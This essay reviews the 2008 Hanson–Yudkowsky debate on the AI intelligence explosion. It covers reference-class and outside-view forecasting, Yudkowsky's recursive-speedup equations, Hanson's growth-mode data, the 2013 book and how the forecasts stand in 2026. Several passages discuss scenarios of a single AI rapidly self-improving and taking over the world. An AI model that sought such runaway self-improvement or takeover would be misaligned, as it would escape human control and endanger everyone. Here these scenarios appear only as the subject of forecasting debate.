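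Hanson answered that economists start with a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky thought this hid the important difference between more workers and faster ones, since nine women cannot have a baby in one month. If chips became 100 times faster, he argued, a laboratory could run 100 times as many researchers, run the same ones 100 times as fast, or mix the two. Because it would choose whatever worked best, the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up time 100-fold. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately.

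Hanson did not say how many new assumptions were too many. In a much later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he still called unvetted abstractions his main criticism of AI risk discussions. He suggested testing a concept against examples and checking it against related concepts, but acknowledged that "there is no general answer". Experts may well recognize a badly tested model without an exact rule. But without such a rule, Yudkowsky could not tell whether Hanson was rejecting his models because they were new or because of their conclusions.

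### Researchers who run on their own computers

Yudkowsky derived his model of faster researchers in *Sustained Strong Recursion* on 5 December. He used "recursion" to mean feeding the output of a process back into the process. He began with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income stays at $100,500 if he spends the interest, but his wealth grows exponentially if he keeps reinvesting it.

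One reader had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would have been about 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers had been limited to computers from 1998, and about 17 if they had had computers from 2018. Such small differences would mean that the feedback was weak, but he admitted that he had no inside knowledge of Intel.

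He then imagined that the engineers, their customers and their investors were all brain emulations running on the engineers' own chips, and that their robots sped up to match. Chips six doublings ahead would make everyone work 64 times as fast.

In the model, *t* is calendar time, *y* is the amount of time that the researchers have experienced, and *s* is the speed of computers. For human researchers *y* equals *t*, and Moore's law is *s* = e^*t*. Yudkowsky supposed that progress really depends on experienced time, so *s* = e^*y*. Since the researchers themselves run at speed *s*, their experienced time grows as:

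d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* depends on the starting point. If *y* is zero at the start, *C* is 1 and the speed of computers is:

*s* = 1/(1 − *t*)

With an 18-month doubling time, one unit of *t* is about 26 months.

| Months elapsed | Speed on the old trend | Speed with researchers on their own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 19.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
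| 23.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 25.7 | 2.7 | 100 |

The formula gives infinite speed at 26 months. Yudkowsky's verbal description has the first doubling take 18 months, the second nine, and so on, which adds up to 36 months. The totals differ because the researchers in the verbal description get faster chips only when each doubling is complete, while in the formula they speed up continuously.

He expected physical limits to stop the growth before speed became infinite. He also allowed for uneven progress. If chips stalled until researchers had done another ten years of work, researchers running at 64 times human speed would finish it in about eight weeks. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and that it left out the more interesting possibility of smarter minds.

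The explosive result depends on how much progress each year of research brings. If computer speed rose only in proportion to research time, the same feedback would produce ordinary exponential growth. If it rose with the square root of research time, growth would be linear. The result also requires factories and experiments to speed up along with the thinkers, because any slow step would hold back the rest. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that if sensors and robots were the bottleneck, their rate of improvement should go into the equation instead.

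### Hanson's objections to explosive growth

Hanson had attacked this kind of forecast the day before, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*. In a hockey-stick plan, sales stay flat for a while and then shoot upward, as in many dotcom-era business plans. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. It stands to lose a million dollars in the slow cases and make billions in the fast ones, so it calls itself a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1%. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions, however many models allow it.

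He also thought that Yudkowsky overrated feedback loops, which are common in ordinary economies. Cheaper transport, for example, lets people trade over a larger area and so specialize more, including in making better transport. In *Wrapping Up*, on 7 December, he wrote that dozens of factors usually influence one another, "yet usually it all adds up to exponential growth", with rare jumps to faster rates. Someone who picks two factors that speed each other up and leaves out the rest, including diminishing returns, can easily derive infinite growth. A real explosion would require a loop much stronger than everything working against it.

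Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. But he pointed out that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, grow explosively. He also pointed out that many limits on human economies come from poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, and he saw no reason why these should limit a single mind. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a single mind would also run out of easy improvements.

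The disagreement depended on how quickly improvements become harder to find compared with how quickly researchers get better at finding them, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measured this. Hanson could point to a long record in which growth rarely exploded, but humans had done the research throughout that record, and in Yudkowsky's scenario AI would do it instead.

### What the models left out

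Yudkowsky returned to his model on 8 December, in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He argued that it was at least as simple and as well grounded in experience as Hanson's 1998 model, and suspected that Hanson had other reasons for rejecting it. Yudkowsky's own deepest objection was that Hanson filled his models with "little black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less. He wanted to know what would happen if someone opened the boxes and made the minds larger, faster or better designed.

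Hanson replied the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that every usable model leaves out almost everything, as when physicists ignore friction, and that a model should be judged by whether its omissions mislead. He said economists usually could not tell whether the agents in their models were humans or AIs. He thought he had already allowed for better minds, since economists assume that people can improve any product. He said that how easily people could improve minds was "exactly the debate we've been having".

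They also disagreed about timescales. Hanson had summarized Yudkowsky as guessing that an AI might go from weak to world-conquering within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a week seems short only to humans, since a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations in that time. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he argued that an AI's takeoff would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ operations or more than 10¹⁹, so it would last less than a week or more than a century. He considered the range in between narrow on a scale running from the Planck time, an extremely short interval, to the age of the universe.

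Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and its weakness is the choice of scale. The range in between covers only about four of the 61 powers of ten on his scale, but it covers more than half of the possibilities for someone who expects a takeoff to last between an hour and a thousand years. This choice affects the answer as strongly as the choice of reference class does in an outside view, and he gave no causal reason for it.

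By then Hanson thought "the real sticking point" was locality: whether a rapid rise would happen inside one project or spread across the world economy. He argued that if developers shared common standards and AIs improved mainly by accumulating knowledge, the whole industry might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. A project could get far ahead only if it found a long series of powerful insights into how to design a mind. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it about a million-fold, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

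Yudkowsky's growth equation describes an entire civilization of researchers speeding up at once, so even if it were correct, it would give no reason to expect one AI to get far ahead of the others. He argued for that separately in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, where he said that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned or to use improvements to one another's code.

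## The 2013 book and the argument since

In 2009 Yudkowsky moved from Overcoming Bias to a new community blog, LessWrong, where the argument about the outside view continued. A user called taw wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion belongs with "beliefs in coming of a new world". Taw argued that people should dismiss the idea because, by taw's count, no such belief had ever come true. Yudkowsky answered taw in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) and returned to Hanson's June 2008 forecast.

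Much of the post repeated Yudkowsky's position from 2008, but he now separated two claims that Hanson had made together. The first was the forecast of the next growth mode, and the second was that arguments about an AI's inner workings would probably make the forecast worse. The growth record supports only the first claim, and the evidence for the second came from studies of everyday plans. In one study, people who described when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Yudkowsky accepted that details had misled the shoppers, but he didn't think this showed that details mislead people about AI.

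Hanson protested in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He now described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually kept talking, but said the June post had dismissed further argument in advance as showing off. Another reader pointed out that someone can predict an argument will be weak without refusing to hear it. Hanson seems to have been doing this, since he had promised to listen. He still needed evidence from cases closer to AI than shopping.

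One commenter pointed to the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts who relied on one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky, who had not read Tetlock's book, was not surprised that the experts did badly, but he was suspicious of any model built after the events. Tetlock's results extend the case for outside views well beyond homework and shopping, although politics has far more past cases than AI does.

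Yudkowsky also gave the name "reference class tennis" to disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own. If he had to play, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too conservative. But he thought the exercise was empty because any outcome would seem to confirm one of the classes. People would compare AI to the origin of life after a local takeoff, to farming after a worldwide speedup, and to a failed prophecy if nothing happened.

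Yudkowsky took another example from Hanson's own practice. Hanson thought that past examples of contact were the obvious guide to a meeting with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extend the trend toward more peaceful contact instead, since he used much the same reasoning to predict that AIs would trade with humans. Two people who agree on the past cases can still make different predictions, because one can use the average of those cases and the other their trend.

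### What the book kept

MIRI published the debate in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The foreword dates the debate to late 2008, but Hanson says in an essay reprinted near the end of the book that it ran from June to December. The June posts *Outside View of Singularity*, *The Outside View's Domain* and *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* are not among the book's 62 chapters and appear only in links, footnotes and quotations. The book does include one post from that month, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (23 June), in which Yudkowsky introduced his idea of a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets.

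As a result, the book begins with a different comparison. In the first chapter, from 12 November, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool whose tools improve one another so quickly that it plans to "take over the world". He asks what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. His nearest real example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson is again taking an outside view, this time with ambitious teams of toolmakers as the reference class. Such a team resembles a small AI project more closely than farming does, but Hanson describes only one such team in any detail.

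Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the work. A word processor saves time on typing, but the writer's brain still has to produce the sentences. Making a component 50% better improves the whole system by 2.5% if that component accounts for 5% of performance, and by 25% if it accounts for half.

The dispute over forecasting methods runs through seven chapters:

| Chapter | Author and title | Subject |
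|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yudkowsky, *The Weak Inside View* | When trends stop being a guide |
| 8 | Hanson, *Abstraction, Not Analogy* | Choosing concepts by their usefulness |
| 9 | Yudkowsky, *Whence Your Abstractions?* | Where those concepts come from |
| 36 | Hanson, *Test Near, Apply Far* | Testing concepts on familiar cases first |
| 38 | Yudkowsky, *Underconstrained Abstractions* | Rival concepts that fit the same past |
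| 39 | Hanson, *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* | Models that predict explosive growth |
| 47 | Yudkowsky, *True Sources of Disagreement* | What Hanson's models leave out |

The editing makes one exchange harder to follow. In the blog version of *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson wrote of "the previous major singularities, such as humans, farming, and industry". The book changes "singularities" to "transitions". The editors made the same change in one line of Yudkowsky's reply, but kept the passage in which he objects to using the word "singularity" for all these events. In chapter 9, Yudkowsky is therefore objecting to a word that no longer appears in chapter 8. Readers can find it only by going back to chapter 5, where he quotes the June forecast. His objection to the grouping makes sense under either name, but it looks pedantic when the original word is missing.

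The book quotes a paragraph with Hanson's growth forecast and lists Yudkowsky's three kinds of problem without elaboration. It omits the dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*, including Plato's unanswered question about how well causal reasoning has done with unfamiliar things. It also omits Hanson's comment that outside views do not trump inside views, and without that comment he looks more dogmatic than he was.

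### Sotala's summary and Hanson's later essays

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala partly corrects the omission in a long summary near the end of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. Sotala repeats Hanson's June argument about inequality and describes its conclusion as an outside view. But he puts Yudkowsky's three kinds of problem in one section and Hanson's defense of tested abstractions in another, so readers can easily miss that Hanson was replying to Yudkowsky's scheme.

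The summary also includes an argument that bears on Hanson's growth data. Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to test his theory against history, and Yudkowsky replied that population growth can fail to reflect progress. Suppose a new kind of wolf needs 10% more energy a day but hunts 20% better. It can replace the old kind, yet if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves. Hanson's series measures the hunting era by population, so it could miss such improvements. The argument also makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to check, because it casts doubt on one of the few long records available.

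Hanson's two closing essays rely much less on the June forecast, and neither uses the phrase "outside view". He wrote *Debating Yudkowsky* in July 2011, after the two debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate the audience favored Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40, and afterwards it favored Hanson's by 33 to 32. Hanson thought this reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

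By 2011, Hanson thought the main question was how many powerful insights into the general design of minds remained undiscovered. He gave five reasons to expect few. Two came from history: most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and the earlier transitions seemed to depend on better ways of spreading innovations. The other three concerned AI itself, so he was now arguing largely from the details of the field. Veteran researchers told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat, who had built a program that could modify its own rules, concluded that AI mainly lacked knowledge. Most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously".

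In *Foom Debate, Again*, from February 2013, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's complaint that he treated farming and industry as his "one true analogy". He said that no natural law required the next transition to resemble them. They provided only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior", a starting estimate that other evidence could change. He also made a new argument based on frequency. Dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up greatly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause another jump without some reason to think it unusually powerful.

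This is a better use of history than extending a line through three jumps. If there had been 60 such factors, the starting estimate would be 5%. But the number of factors depends on how finely one divides the causes of growth, and Yudkowsky claimed exactly the exception Hanson allowed. Deciding whether self-redesign is unusually powerful requires an argument about causes.

### The Lucas critique

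Yudkowsky (2013) made his fullest case for causal models in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper is the last chapter of the book and takes up about 150 pages. Section 2.1 contrasts the outside view with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Because a new policy can change the behavior that produces a pattern, Lucas wanted economists to model the microfoundations that govern that behavior, such as preferences, technology and scarce resources.

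Lucas's example was the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which lower unemployment came with higher inflation. Suppose that reducing unemployment by one point requires inflation to be one point higher than people expect. If they expect 2%, the government can achieve that reduction with 3% inflation. But once workers and firms expect 3%, keeping unemployment that low requires 4%, and then 5%. The old curve described a period when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, and it shifted when the policy changed.

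In 2008 Yudkowsky had made the same kind of objection to Ray Kurzweil's graph of Moore's law. According to the paper, he once put it to Kurzweil in person. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the engineers' intelligence. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He estimated that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human, so a year of thought would take 31 seconds. Such a mind could do all the thinking from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It seemed absurd to him that it would still need 18 months to double the speed of its computers.

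Yudkowsky applied the critique to Hanson's brain emulations as well. Hanson had modeled an economy that could quickly copy human-level workers. Yudkowsky expected more copies to help least, larger or faster minds to help more, and better-designed minds to help most. One fast processor can imitate several slow ones, but the reverse is not always true, and no number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's job. He argued that leaving out the better options would predictably make Hanson underestimate growth. Hanson replied to a draft, much as he had in 2008, that every model excludes important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that Hanson's exclusions all biased the answer in the same direction.

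He repeated his complaint about rival reference classes and also objected that the answers people drew from them were too precise for the evidence. He did not think anyone could know that the next growth mode would have a doubling time of between a month and a year. He admitted that this argument was itself suspicious, since it amounted to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either!" He also conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

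The paper improves on the 2008 posts in one important way. Yudkowsky listed many records of progress and argued that one causal model should fit them all, where he had earlier looked for the single past case that AI most resembled. Having to fit more records leaves an author less freedom to choose a convenient model. For instance, the model had to fit both the exponential growth of computing power and the growth of scientific papers, whose number doubled about every 27 years without a clear increase in the pace of discovery.

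One item on his list also repairs his 2008 equation for researchers who run on their own chips. The equation treated Moore's law as the product of steady research, but in 2013 he noted that Intel's research effort had grown exponentially too, only more slowly than computing power. Suppose that total research, *R*, doubles every four years and computing power every two. Each doubling of research then brings four times the power. If the researchers ran on the chips they designed, and research proceeded in proportion to computing power, it would follow

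d*R*/d*t* = *R*²

in suitable units, which still reaches infinity in a finite time. If research and computing power had doubled at the same rate, the right-hand side would be *R*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Whether the model explodes therefore depends on a ratio that people can measure, although they still have to assume that it stays the same when machines do the research.

The Lucas critique is a weaker objection to Hanson's growth series than to Kurzweil's graph. Kurzweil extended one trend past a change in its causes. Hanson's series consists of such changes, from brains to farms to factories, so he could answer that his pattern had already survived them, though he had only two or three jumps as evidence. The critique also implies only that an old pattern may fail. Yudkowsky still had to show what would replace it, and his estimates of the returns to faster or better minds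 remained rough.

### Arguments over the term

In *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, suggested that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". He argued that the definite article makes one reference class seem privileged, which encourages overconfidence, and that it tends to end conversations that should move on to how much weight each class deserves. He recommended combining several outside views and then adjusting the result for anything one knows about the case. To choose a restaurant, for example, you might forecast how much you will like the food by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual taste, then adjust that forecast if you have just eaten a berry that makes sour things taste sweet.

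His advice answers taw well, since nobody has to choose between failed prophecies and economic revolutions as the reference class. It also addresses one forecaster's later complaint that Yudkowsky, in section 2.1, had attacked reliance on a single fragile reference class, when the better practice is to combine many weak ones. It would not have settled Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson, because the two would have given the classes very different weights for causal reasons.

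*Model Combination and Adjustment* also gives an example of causal reasoning clashing with a trend, something Yudkowsky could not think of in 2008. The speed of single processors had risen for decades, through several changes of technology. An engineer who understood heat and power could have expected the rise to stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. When a commenter asked whether anyone had really predicted this, a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the chip industry's forecasts. The industry had identified the main obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop. The industry's published targets for processor speed still followed the trend and remained far too high.

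In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for dropping the term "outside view". People were using it for trends, expert opinion, intuitive corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea was too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried mainly that people trusted these other methods because of experiments that had tested something else, and he wanted them to name the method they were using. Some readers thought this went too far. One argued that most intellectuals still neglect outside views, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough.

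Yudkowsky predicted that people would call their favorite comparisons "reference class forecasting" instead. He proposed treating a forecast as only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. This rule works for textbooks, but it is too lenient when the past cases vary widely. Animal brains, farms and factories are so different that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from one another. Hanson's forecast might then pass, even though such a varied class is weaker evidence about its next member. A good test would also have to account for how many past cases there are and how closely their results agree.

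### The forecasts and the record to late 2026

Hanson's growth forecast remains untested. World output still grows by a few percent a year, and at 3% it takes more than 23 years to double. The series pointed to a jump later this century, perhaps in the 2070s, so ordinary growth in 2026 is hardly evidence against it. Yudkowsky did not expect an immediate takeoff either. In the 2010 discussion, he said he thought it most likely between 2030 and 2050.

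Hanson's guess about brain emulation has been less accurate. In 2008 he expected it to take two to six decades and to arrive before directly programmed AI, partly because most veteran AI researchers thought their own approach was many decades from success. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while trained neural networks already do a great deal of skilled work. Yudkowsky was closer on the order of events, though wrong about neural networks. The growth series doesn't depend on which technology comes first, so Hanson's mistake doesn't affect it.

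Hanson's 2011 view of what would make AI powerful has held up better. He stressed knowledge and hardware over design, and today's systems owe much of their ability to enormous amounts of text and computing power. But at the time he was defending Cyc, Lenat's later project, which relied on people entering knowledge by hand, whereas the networks that succeeded acquired it through training.

So far, the competition between developers also looks more like Hanson's picture, in which knowledge leaks and rivals keep up, than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have models of similar strength, and the best models that anyone can download are only months behind. This does not yet test what happens when AI improves itself with little human help. If progress became much faster, rivals could stay equally close in time but end up much further apart in power. A three-month lead makes an AI about 19% more capable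 than its rival if ability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if ability doubles every month.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so the feedback that Yudkowsky described has begun. It need not be explosive yet, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in discussing Engelbart. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of it, research would go ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends mostly on the work that AI cannot yet do. The event on which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most in 2008, a sudden takeover by a single AI, has not happened. Even if it never does, that one outcome would be weak evidence of whose estimate of its chances was better.
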